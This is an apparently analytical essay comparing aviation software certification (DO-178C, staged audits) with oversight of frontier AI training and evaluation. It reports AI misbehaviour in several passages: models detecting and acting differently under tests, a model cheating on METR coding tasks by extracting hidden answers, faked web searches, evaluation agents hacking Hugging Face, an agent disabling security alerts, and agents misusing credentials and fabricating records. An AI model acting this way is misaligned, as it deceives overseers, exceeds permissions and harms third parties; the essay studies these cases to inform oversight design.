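# Auditing AI during development: what staged oversight of airborne software offers and where it fails

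## How regulators check airborne software while it is being developed

Airborne software is the code that runs on board an aircraft. It moves control surfaces, holds altitude, manages fuel and draws the pilots' displays. Aviation authorities in the United States and Europe check this software during development instead of waiting to test the finished product. They agree a plan with the company early on, inspect the work at several stages, and let authorised specialists, often the company's own employees, make many of the formal judgements. This staged oversight is one possible template for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day), whose developers also work for months before the public sees a product.

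### The parties and the standard

The applicant is the company that asks for approval. It usually makes the aircraft or the engine, and a supplier may write the code. The authority is the government body that grants or refuses approval. In the United States this is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and in Europe it is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Designees are people or organisations that the authority empowers to make compliance findings on its behalf. A compliance finding is a formal determination that a design or a piece of evidence meets a stated requirement. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) describes a division of labour in which developers produce the evidence, designees evaluate it, and the authority oversees the designees.

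Authorities certify software only as part of a complete aircraft or engine, according to Rushby (2011) in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*. Makers of individual items of equipment can seek a separate authorisation for the item, including its software. Software is not certified alone because the danger of a failure depends on what the software is used for, which only the aircraft's design determines. In *ML meets aerospace*, Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024) describe a small machine-learning system they built to recognise which lamp someone has plugged into an aircraft's computer. A failure could be catastrophic when the system serves the emergency lighting, but is minor when it serves the cabin lighting.

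Developers of airborne software normally follow the standard DO-178C, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*. Two industry bodies wrote it together, RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, where it is called ED-12C. According to *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the FAA, the first edition came out in 1982, followed by a revision in 1985 and a complete rewrite, DO-178B, in 1992. The committee for DO-178C met from March 2005 to November 2011, and regulators recognised the standard in 2013. Rushby adds that these committees include all interested parties and that the law requires them to meet in public.

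DO-178C is not law, however. The airworthiness regulations require, for instance, that a catastrophic failure be extremely improbable, but they do not specify how a company must show this for software. The FAA states what it will accept in an advisory circular, *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), which calls DO-178C "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of showing compliance. The circular is optional, but a company that uses it must follow it in every applicable respect, which means satisfying all the objectives for its software and providing supporting data on request. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) has the same structure. It allows a company to use another method if the method meets the underlying requirements, gives an equivalent level of software safety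 and has EASA's approval.

Few companies have much reason to propose an alternative to DO-178C. The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018), written for its own staff, assume that applicants will propose DO-178C or its predecessor, and warn that any other route may need extra policy for that project. So the standard is voluntary but has come to work much like a rule, though the FAA can still accept something better.

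### Objectives and software levels

The core of DO-178C is a list of objectives, which are statements that the developer must be able to show are true. Typical examples in *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025) are "High-level requirements are verifiable" and "Algorithms are accurate". The standard also contains suggested activities for meeting the objectives and descriptions of the evidence to keep. Holloway and Graydon found that an applicant may adopt other activities if the authority agrees. A company can therefore write its software in one long sequence or in short cycles. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (Umer, 2025) describes a flight-control team that switched from one long sequence to short cycles and still met the objectives for the highest grade.

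The number of objectives that apply depends on the software level, a grade from A to E based on the worst effect a failure could have.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | What tests must exercise in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 71 | Each condition in a decision, shown to change the outcome by itself |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew that can no longer cope | 69 | Every outcome of every decision |
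| C | Major: marked loss of function, heavier workload, physical distress | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor: slight loss of capability or comfort | 26 | No set amount |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | No set amount |

Umer and Rapita Systems, a vendor of testing tools, agree on these counts. Older texts give the DO-178B counts, which are 66, 65, 57 and 28 for levels A to D.

Levels A and B differ by only two objectives, and much of the extra rigour at the highest level comes from the requirements in the testing column and from independence. When the standard requires an objective "with independence", someone other than the person who did the work must check it. Higher levels require this for more objectives. The requirement affects how the whole company is organised. In the company that Umer studied, five to ten developers wrote the flight-control software, while twelve to twenty others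 worked in separate groups for testing, quality assurance, version control and contact with the authority.

The requirements drop sharply between Levels C and D. According to the FAA's circular, the approved design for Level D software does not include the source code or the description of the software's internal design. The developer still has to show that the finished program meets its high-level requirements. Level D is the closest DO-178C comes to treating software as a closed box, and the standard allows it only where failure would have minor effects.

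These checks address only whether the code meets its requirements. Code that does so can still be dangerous if the requirements are wrong. The aircraft's safety assessment, a separate process with its own guidelines, covers whether the requirements are the right ones. Holloway and Graydon count reliance on that process, and on the system requirements that come out of it, among the foundations of the argument for DO-178C.

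### One Level A project, from start to certificate

Suppose a company is developing a flight control computer, and one of its functions is to hold the aircraft at a chosen altitude. Safety engineers begin with a hazard assessment, asking what would happen if the function stopped, worked incorrectly, or activated when it shouldn't. If the worst outcome is the loss of the aircraft, they assign the software to Level A.

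The authorities take "extremely improbable" to mean about one failure in a billion flight hours, and Rushby reproduces a derivation of the figure. A hundred aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulate about 10⁷ hours. If each aircraft has ten systems, each with ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions, there are 100 conditions per aircraft. For a catastrophe not to be expected in the life of the type, the probability of each condition must be no more than about 1/(10⁷ × 100), or 10⁻⁹, per flight hour.

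None of the software objectives measures a failure rate. They concern correctness, and a higher level demands more of it. Rushby calls this a conundrum that has had too little attention. He favours the answer that more assurance raises the probability that the software is perfect, meaning that it will never cause a safety failure however long it runs. He argues that this probability can then be used to derive a bound on the failure rate. This is a reasonable answer, though the probability is subjective.

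Once the level is set, the applicant writes a certification plan (the Plan for Software Aspects of Certification) and agrees on it with the authority. Further plans cover development, verification, version control and quality assurance. The authority also decides how much of the project it will inspect itself, which is called its level of involvement.

The engineers then write requirements. High-level requirements state what the software must do, such as hold the selected altitude within a given tolerance and hand control back to the pilot when a sensor fails. Low-level requirements give the logic in enough detail for a programmer to write code from them. The team records links in both directions between requirements, design, code and tests, a practice called traceability. With these links, anyone can start from a line of code and find the requirement that justifies it, or start from a requirement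 and find the test that checks it.

Verification runs alongside development. Reviewers read the requirements, design and code, and testers run the program against the requirements, first in pieces and then on the real hardware. At Level A, they also measure which parts of the code the tests have run. Because the tests are based on the requirements, any code they don't run means that either a requirement is missing or the code should not be there.

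The authority or its designees usually conduct four audits, covering planning, development, verification and the final state of the project. The FAA's guidelines let the number and scope of reviews vary with the circumstances of each project, including the software level, the novelty of the design and the applicant's experience. Before official ground or flight tests, inspectors also confirm that the software version loaded into the aircraft is the one on record.

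At the end of the project, the applicant submits a Software Accomplishment Summary, which explains how the project met its plan and lists the evidence. If the authority accepts it, the software becomes part of the aircraft's approved design and is covered by the aircraft's certificate rather than one of its own. If the code changes later, the company must analyse what the change could affect and repeat the verification that the analysis shows is needed.

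### How a company makes a frontier model

Luettig and colleagues observe that the aviation process assumes that people design the system. The engineers of a frontier model design the network's structure, the training program and the tests, but they do not write the rules by which the finished model answers a question. Those rules are contained in the model's weights, an enormous set of numbers that the training program adjusts step by step.

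The company starts by gathering text, computer code, images and other material from the web, licensed collections and the output of earlier models. It then filters this material and decides how much of each kind to use. Before training a large model, engineers usually train a series of small ones to predict how the large one will turn out and to choose its size.

Pre-training is the long, expensive run that follows. As the model processes a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. The error at each point is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. This error is close to zero when *p* is near 1 and large when *p* is near 0. The training program adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the average error, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The model learns subjects such as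 chemistry and programming because they help it predict the next token, although nobody specifies that it should learn them.

A pre-trained model continues text but makes a poor assistant. Engineers train it further on examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, each attempt is graded, and the training program makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grade may come from an automatic test, such as whether a program runs, from a second model trained to predict what people prefer, or from a person. Much of a model's skill at long tasks, such as repairing software or operating other programs, and much of its manner towards users come from this phase. A model can also learn to score well without doing what its designers intended.

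Throughout training, the company saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at a given moment. Checkpoints protect against hardware failures and let engineers return to an earlier point and train the model differently. Engineers can also produce several models from one checkpoint by training it further in different ways. Staff test some of the checkpoints for general ability and for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

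Employees often start using a promising checkpoint for their own work before training has ended, including research and programming for the next model. The company later releases the model with filters and monitoring around it, frequently to selected customers first and then to the public. Most companies publish a report on their tests at about the same time. After release, the company may train the weights further, change the standing instructions that accompany each conversation, connect the model to new tools or adjust the filters. Any of these changes can affect what the system does for users.

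### The two sequences side by side

The table follows the order of the aviation project. An empty cell means that frontier model development has no settled step of that kind. Some companies let outsiders test or review their models, but under voluntary agreements rather than as a required stage of every project.

| Step | Airborne software, Level A | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Grade the risk | Hazard assessment sets the software level early | Tests for dangerous capabilities, mostly once training has produced them |
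| Agree a plan with an authority | Certification plan | |
| State what the product must do | Detailed requirements at two levels | A general description of wanted behaviour |
| Build it | Design and code written from the requirements | Data selection, pre-training, reinforcement learning |
| Link each part to its purpose | Traceability | |
| Preserve versions | Controlled baselines | Checkpoints |
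| Check the work | Reviews, tests and code coverage, with independence | Evaluations of checkpoints and of the near-final model |
| Submit to inspection at set stages | Four stage audits | |
| Operate before approval | Test flights with a confirmed version | Internal use |
| Sum up the evidence | Software Accomplishment Summary | The company's published report |
| Approve | The authority certifies the aircraft | Release, in most countries on the company's own decision |
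| Change it afterwards | Impact analysis and renewed verification | Updates to weights, instructions, tools and filters |

Some of the filled cells match only loosely, such as those in the row on versions. Under DO-178C, as Umer explains, the company must keep enough to reconstruct any certified state of the software, including a record of the tools and equipment that produced it. A checkpoint holds the model's weights and usually some values, such as the step count, that let training resume after an interruption. To find out how the model came to be that way, an auditor also needs the data, the training code, the scoring methods and the log of decisions made during the run, which the company needs to have kept separately.

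## Why testing only the finished system is not enough

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long an authority would have to test a finished flight computer to be satisfied, from testing alone, that it rarely fails. They concluded that no practical amount of testing is enough for the most critical software. This is one of the main arguments for also inspecting how a company writes its software.

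### The arithmetic of test hours

Suppose a system fails with the same probability *p* on every trial, independently of the other trials. The chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers who see no failures can rule out any value of *p* that would have made this chance less than 5%, the conventional threshold. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This is the upper bound on the failure rate, with 95% confidence, after *n* trials without a failure. A thousand such trials therefore support only the claim that the system fails at most about three times per thousand trials.

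Aviation's limit for catastrophic failures is one in a billion flight hours, so by the rule of three, a test would need 3 billion hours without a failure. A fleet of a hundred aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 10,000 years to finish it. A single failure would raise the required total to about 4.7 billion hours. If engineers fix the fault, they have a new program and must start counting again.

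Butler and Finelli also examined two ways around the problem. One is to extrapolate from the rate at which debugging improves a program. In an experiment whose data they reuse, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend held, the program would be reliable enough for aviation after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

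The other way is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in a million executions, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But people tend to make the same mistakes. The researchers Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more coinciding failures than independence predicts. An AI company that multiplies its model's failure rate by the failure rate of the filter around it is also assuming independence, and needs some evidence for it.

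### Cheap trials and the wrong trials

Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that receive few inputs in service, where testers can measure very low failure rates if they can run each input quickly. For a system with one input a day and tests that take a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure at Butler and Finelli's target rate drops from over a million years to 1.3 years. This doesn't help in aviation, because a flight-control computer receives about ten inputs a second or more.

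Language models are much closer to the exception. A company can run many copies at once and collect millions of responses before release. A million clean responses would bound the failure rate at three in a million, which falls well short of the aviation figure but is informative about most kinds of misbehaviour. Testing can still miss very rare failures. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a 2026 OpenAI study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, gives the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A test of one million conversations would have about a one in ten chance of including it, but in a service that handled 100 million conversations a day it would occur ten times a day.

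The 3/*n* rule also holds only if the trials resemble real use and someone judges correctly whether each one failed. Increasing *n* doesn't ensure either condition. If a million test prompts differ from those in real use, the very tight bound they give doesn't apply to the failure rate in real use.

In most AI evaluations, testers write scenarios by hand or choose prompts that are likely to make a model fail. This is a good way to stress a model, but it doesn't show well how often the model will fail in use. Williams and colleagues came closer to aviation's idea of operating conditions by using conversations between users and an earlier ChatGPT model. They removed identifying information, cut each conversation off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. Automatic graders then counted replies in 20 categories of misbehaviour. The study drew on about 1.3 million conversations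 from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the last of the four, the team froze its predictions before looking at the results from actual use.

The forecasts were useful but uneven. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. But overall, its forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming no change from the previous model. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later measured 35.2, or 21 times as many. It attributes most of its largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which are at least partly fixable.

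Models that operate other software are harder to simulate, because each step depends on files and services outside the conversation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a test in which a second model imitated the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. A third model was then shown a real session and an imitation, and tried to pick the real one. At first it chose wrongly 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing, once the imitating model could draw on the original session, a matching copy of the code and records of past tool responses.

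Outside testers are also at a disadvantage because the most representative conversations belong to the developer. When Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, the typical error grew from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Such forecasts are still helpful for ordinary chat, but nobody has yet shown that a public substitute works for models that act through tools.

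### Models that recognise tests

A flight-control program given the same inputs behaves the same way on a test bench as in the air. But a language model can often infer from its prompt that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and it may behave differently as a result.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to classify transcripts as coming from evaluations or from real use. They measured the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each commercial family the newest model did best. However, the ratings of real transcripts depended noticeably on which model had produced them, and a model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it unprompted.

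OpenAI's own tests were even easier to spot. In the deployment study, a detector based on GPT-5.2 labelled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from each group of conventional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. It mostly relied on obvious features, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named solution.py. The rate for transcripts from simulated deployments was much closer to the rate for real conversations.

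The resulting bias can make a model look either safer or less safe than it is. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) reviews evidence that models take fewer covert actions in tests for scheming when they reason explicitly about being tested, and that removing this reasoning can bring the covert actions back. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) presents the opposite possibility, that some misbehaviour in tests is a performance for the researchers. In its experiments, models told they were talking to real users still indicated in 15% to 55% of cases that they were in a test, and prompts in the style of AI researchers raised the rate further.

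According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a third party declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model remarked too often that it was being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, states that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra.

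The scores still have some value. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) say in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness of being tested has already affected the results of alignment evaluations. But in December 2026 OpenAI reported a study of models that do a lot of metagaming, which means reasoning about the oversight process. These models respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests, the opposite of what one would expect if they behaved better because they were being tested. Models that scored better in the tests also tended to behave better in production.

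If that holds up, a test can rank models in roughly the right order but give inaccurate rates of misbehavior. That is enough for a developer choosing between two versions, but not for an authority deciding whether a rate is acceptable. OpenAI reports the direction of these effects but not their size, and it is reporting on its own products, so an auditor would want the data before relying on the ranking.

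### One model, three measurements

Judging whether a trial failed can be as hard as choosing the trial. In June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The test had more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

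GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same standard set-up. METR considers a model to be cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The measurement depended almost entirely on how METR treated such attempts.

| How METR treated the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
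|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks |

METR did not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure measures the length of task the model completes honestly, while counting it as success comes closer to measuring what it can do by any means. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

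METR still concluded that the model was not far beyond its rivals in software and research tasks. But it based even this judgement largely on evidence from outside the test, namely other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

METR found the openness of the model's cheating fairly reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. It also credited OpenAI with not training the model against its written reasoning, since such training might teach a model to hide its intentions. A later model that misbehaved less could therefore be better behaved or simply better at avoiding detection. METR considers it impossible to tell which in a conventional test before release, because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems. The praise calls for some caution because OpenAI had to approve the report before publication,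 but the point about testing does not flatter OpenAI.

### Harm before release

All of this overlooks the danger that can arise before a product goes on sale. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in the evaluation joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company discovered on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its agents were probably responsible. OpenAI later paused some of its training, and in September a US senator opened an inquiry.

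An authority with powers only at release could have done nothing about this, since the evaluation itself was the hazardous activity. Aviation inspectors don't leave testing entirely to the applicant. They check the software version before test flights. The AI equivalent would be to check the arrangements for a dangerous evaluation before anyone runs it.

Internal use carries similar risks. OpenAI says it paused its own use of a model built for long tasks after a series of incidents. In its December account, it also mentions an agent that disabled security alerts after a user told it not to send messages on Slack, the workplace chat service. The agent took the instruction to include monitoring notifications. Neither case involved a released product causing trouble for a customer.

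These early failures can also improve later tests. OpenAI turned the incidents with its long-task model into evaluations and found that models which improved on them also behaved more safely in production. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI also tracks signs of misalignment from step to step and uses them when deciding whether to continue, change or pause a run. An examiner who arrives after training can read the log of those signs, if the company kept one, but can no longer ask the company to stop the run.

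Evaluators may also have little time to test the finished system. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the nonprofit SecureBio had four business days to assess the biological capabilities of OpenAI's Astra model before release. According to the voluntary standard SecureBio follows, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

### Whether inspecting the process works any better

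The limits of testing are not evidence that audits of the development process work. Butler and Finelli pointed out that if nobody can measure a failure rate of one in a billion hours, nobody can run an experiment proving that a particular development method achieves it. They argued that the choice between methods for such software has to rest on extrapolation or on reasoning without experiments.

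The remaining evidence is the record of aircraft in service. In 2011, before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in which flight-control software played a part, Rushby wrote that nobody had ascribed any crash in passenger service to a software error. He also counted one accident with serious injuries and several lesser incidents that involved software. He concluded that for DO-178B, the predecessor of the current standard, "it is not known exactly how well it works, nor why".

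Many things other than the standard could explain the good record. Rushby lists thorough investigation of every accident, aircraft designs that change slowly, a small number of experienced suppliers, and manufacturers such as Boeing and Airbus that stay close to those suppliers. No fleet of airliners flies on software developed without these advantages or without the standard, so there is nothing to compare. Companies also keep their internal data private, and researchers learn about the process mainly when an incident leads to a public report. Rushby worried that the industry was already losing some of its advantages as it outsourced more work to firms with no tradition of safety culture.

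He uses his idea of a probability that software is perfect in a rough attempt to separate the contribution of process from that of testing. Perfect software doesn't fail, so

P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure if imperfect).

Aviation regulators in effect assume that imperfect software is certain to fail, so they rely entirely on the development process to prevent failures. Rushby doubts that the process can do this alone. Judging from the incidents, he estimates that recent software fails perhaps once in ten million hours, or more often. Aircraft also undergo extensive whole-system testing, for which developers claim no credit under the standard. He thinks it plausible that this testing keeps the probability that imperfect software fails below one in a thousand. The development process would then only need to keep the probability of imperfection to about one in ten thousand. He admits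 these figures are rough, but they suggest that final tests contribute far more to aviation's record than the paperwork shows.

Regulators of nuclear protection systems instead assume the software is imperfect, so they set the first term to 1. They require extensive random testing, typically to show a failure probability below one in a thousand. By the 3/*n* rule, this takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. If they accepted that good development practice left only a one in ten chance of imperfection, 300 trials would be enough.

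The assessment of a frontier model has to start from the nuclear assumption, because nobody seriously claims that such a model might be perfect. An auditor's approval of the training process therefore can't reduce the number of trials in this way. But an authority can still use an inspection of the process to judge whether to believe the trials. The inspection can show whether the developer trained the model on the test questions or against its written reasoning, how the developer counted cheating, and how many versions of a test it ran before reporting one. This is a more modest role than process assurance has in aviation, and it depends much less on the unproven link between good procedure and rare failure.

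### What final tests catch

Process audits can miss mistakes too. Rushby found that essentially all failures of flight software came from wrong requirements and none from programming errors. This suggests that the checks on code work well, but it also means that a team can satisfy every reviewer, link every line of code to a requirement and still build the wrong thing. A test of the whole aircraft might expose the mistake, because the aircraft responds to actual conditions rather than the team's description of them.

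Such tests can also expose faults that arise from interactions between components. In one incident that Rushby cites, false signals that a thrust reverser had unlatched led to the slats, which extend from the front of the wings to give extra lift at low speed, retracting during take-off. Such interactions are another reason not to certify software alone. An AI product also combines a model with standing instructions, tools and filters, but an audit of the training run covers only the model.

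An audit of the process would miss a problem like calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. No training plan would have listed it as a risk, because nobody had thought of it. Williams and colleagues found that an automated search through replies from a simulated deployment would have revealed it before release. OpenAI also has other AI agents try to provoke misbehaviour, using large amounts of computing power and changing the task after each attempt. These agents have found models using other people's credentials to finish a job and fabricating replacement records without telling the user.

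Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, makes a related argument from British defence work. He accepts that measuring reliability is impractical for much software, so standards are unlikely to require it. But he argues that when reliability can be measured, a developer who merely follows the standard may miss chances to reduce the risk. AI reliability can often be measured because trials are easy to run, so an oversight scheme that accepted good records in place of test results would give up some of the best evidence available.

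## Approving a plan before training begins

An inspector who visits a project halfway through needs to know what the developer planned to do. In aviation, the certification plan records this, and the applicant and the authority agree on it before most of the work begins. AI companies do not have to agree on a plan with anyone before they train a frontier model, but some now write documents that serve part of the same purpose.

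### What goes into a certification plan

DO-178C lists the plan's contents. The applicant first describes the aircraft system and its functions, then the software, including how its design keeps a fault in one part from spreading to others. The applicant next states the software level and the failure conditions that justify it.

The applicant then sets out the life cycle, meaning the order of the work, who does what, and the conditions for moving from one stage to the next. Next, the applicant lists the evidence, separating the documents it will submit from those it will only keep available. The plan also includes a schedule so that the authority can arrange its reviews. The last part covers anything unusual, such as reused older software, a programming tool whose output nobody will check, or a method that the standard doesn't describe. The authority needs to know about these early because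 it may have no settled policy on them.

The plan contains little about how the software will behave, since the detailed requirements come later. A company can therefore write a plan for a frontier model without complete requirements, stating before training how the company will work, what it will measure and when it will stop. Grading the risk in advance is harder because the damage a model can do depends partly on abilities it acquires during training, which the company has to forecast. In aviation, the aircraft's design determines how much damage a software failure can do.

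### What the authority agrees to

Under the FAA's guidelines, the first stage audit happens after the applicant has reviewed its own plans, corrected them and put them under version control. The reviewers ask whether a team following these plans would satisfy every applicable objective. They also check the safety assessment and the software level.

The authority therefore agrees only that the applicant's method is acceptable and that the proposed evidence would be enough if the work turns out as described. It does not commit to approving the software. At the final audit, reviewers return to all the objectives and any open problem reports, and a team that followed its plan can still fail. The early agreement reduces the risk that the applicant will learn, after years of work, that its method was never acceptable.

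Plans also change during a project, and the FAA's guidelines allow for this. At the development audit, typically held when at least half of the requirements, design and code are ready, the applicant and the FAA can agree on and record any deviations found so far. At the end of the project, the applicant explains in the Software Accomplishment Summary how the actual work differed from the plan. The applicant may depart from the plan as long as it discloses the changes and the FAA accepts the reasons.

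### "Certified Safe": permission to train

*Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) contains the most detailed proposal for transferring this to AI. It draws mainly on the FAA's certification of whole aircraft types, rather than on DO-178C, and describes a hypothetical US regulator, the Federal AI Administration. A company would need the regulator's approval at several gates.

| Gate | What the company submits | What may begin after approval |
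|---|---|---|
| End of the early design phase | A report of the computing power it plans to use | The certification process, if the total exceeds 10²⁶ operations |
| Before training | An application for authorisation to train | Training |
| End of training | The requirements for release, a plan of tests and the final model | Formal tests against the requirements |
| End of testing | Results, and arguments that they meet each requirement | Release, under stated conditions |

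The application to train a model has five parts. The company specifies the model's design, data and intended use, and breaks down the planned computing power by training phase. It forecasts the model's performance at successive checkpoints, with a tolerance range around each forecast. It describes its safety measures, which must still work if the model is somewhat more capable than expected. It also shows that the data centres are secure enough, given how valuable the model is predicted to be to thieves. A board of officials and independent experts reviews the application and may refuse approval if it can't verify the reasoning behind the forecasts.

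During training, the company compares each checkpoint with the forecast. If the results fall outside the forecast range, it must revise its later forecasts and may have to strengthen its safeguards. In extreme cases the board can halt the run. Salvador gives the example of a model that already matches the best in the world a third of the way through training and is still expected to improve a lot. Companies also have a reason to forecast honestly, because forecasting too high obliges them to pay for safeguards they don't need and forecasting too low risks a pause.

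In aviation, the applicant and the FAA agree on the requirements and the test plan before formal testing begins. Salvador's main proposal for limiting delay is to have the company and the regulator write both documents while the model trains, since frontier training takes months. Companies would also submit test results as they became available, use data centres that had already passed inspection, and follow standard guidance for common requirements. The computing threshold would exempt small projects.

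The scheme cannot entirely avoid the delay caused by a review before training. The US drug regulator takes up to 30 days to review a proposed trial. If the AI board took as long, it would add about 16% to a project of 190 days. That delay is significant, but companies have accepted similar ones without a regulator. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the pre-training of new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident.

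When the requirements are written during training, the company and the regulator see checkpoint results while they are still deciding what the model must achieve. A company that sees a poor result coming can then argue for an easier requirement, which is a more serious drawback than the 30 days. Salvador presents the timing as an advantage, because the regulator can add a requirement when an unexpected ability appears. The FAA similarly adds requirements, called special conditions, for unusual aircraft, and the Airbus A380 had 32 of them. A regulator could prevent companies from negotiating easier requirements by fixing a minimum set before training and allowing only additions afterwards.

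The United States has not set up such a regulator. Salvador took the figure of 10²⁶ operations from a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. People in the industry have since revived the idea of a gate tied to capability. InfoCom reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want companies to prove that their safeguards are adequate before any model passes an agreed capability limit. Their proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits or what role governments would play.

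OpenAI would base the limits largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction error:

perplexity = exp(average of −ln *p*),

where −ln *p* is the pre-training error at each token. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight options. Companies can forecast this number from smaller runs, which makes it attractive for a plan. However, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that its values are hard to compare between companies and that it misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify the values that OpenAI has published, because they come from the company's internal code.

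### The nearest documents companies have now

Most leading developers have a safety framework, a standing policy stating which dangerous capabilities the company looks for and what it will do if it finds them. An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three frameworks, all of which set conditions for halting development or deployment if safeguards proved inadequate and expressed an intention to explore outside oversight. None of these commitments is a plan for a particular training run. Under OpenAI's policy, as described in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before deployment, but only a model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development.

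The people who decide under these frameworks work for the company or sit on its boards. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of the 2025 frameworks, found that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group evaluates models and reports to the leadership and a board committee. Google DeepMind sends its response to internal councils once a model reaches an alert threshold, and Anthropic escalates high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Each review starts with a test result or a judgement of high risk, so the reviewers may have nothing to consider until training has produced a worrying model.

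Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI submit safety documents to an outside body, the European Commission's AI Office. Signing is voluntary and is one way for a company to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, signatories submit a safety and security framework for the company and a report on each model. The model report is due around the time the company puts the model on the European market, long after training began. The Act also requires a company to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed 10²⁵ operations in training. This can give the Commission early warning of a run, but the company does not need a reply before it starts training.

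OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to show how it meets the EU code and a Californian transparency law. The framework covers models that the company has deployed externally and, in some cases, internally, where the risk is that a model gets around oversight. An inspector would find little in it to hold a training team to.

OpenAI proposed something closer to a certification plan in September 2026. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already extended the idea to development decisions, including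 training.

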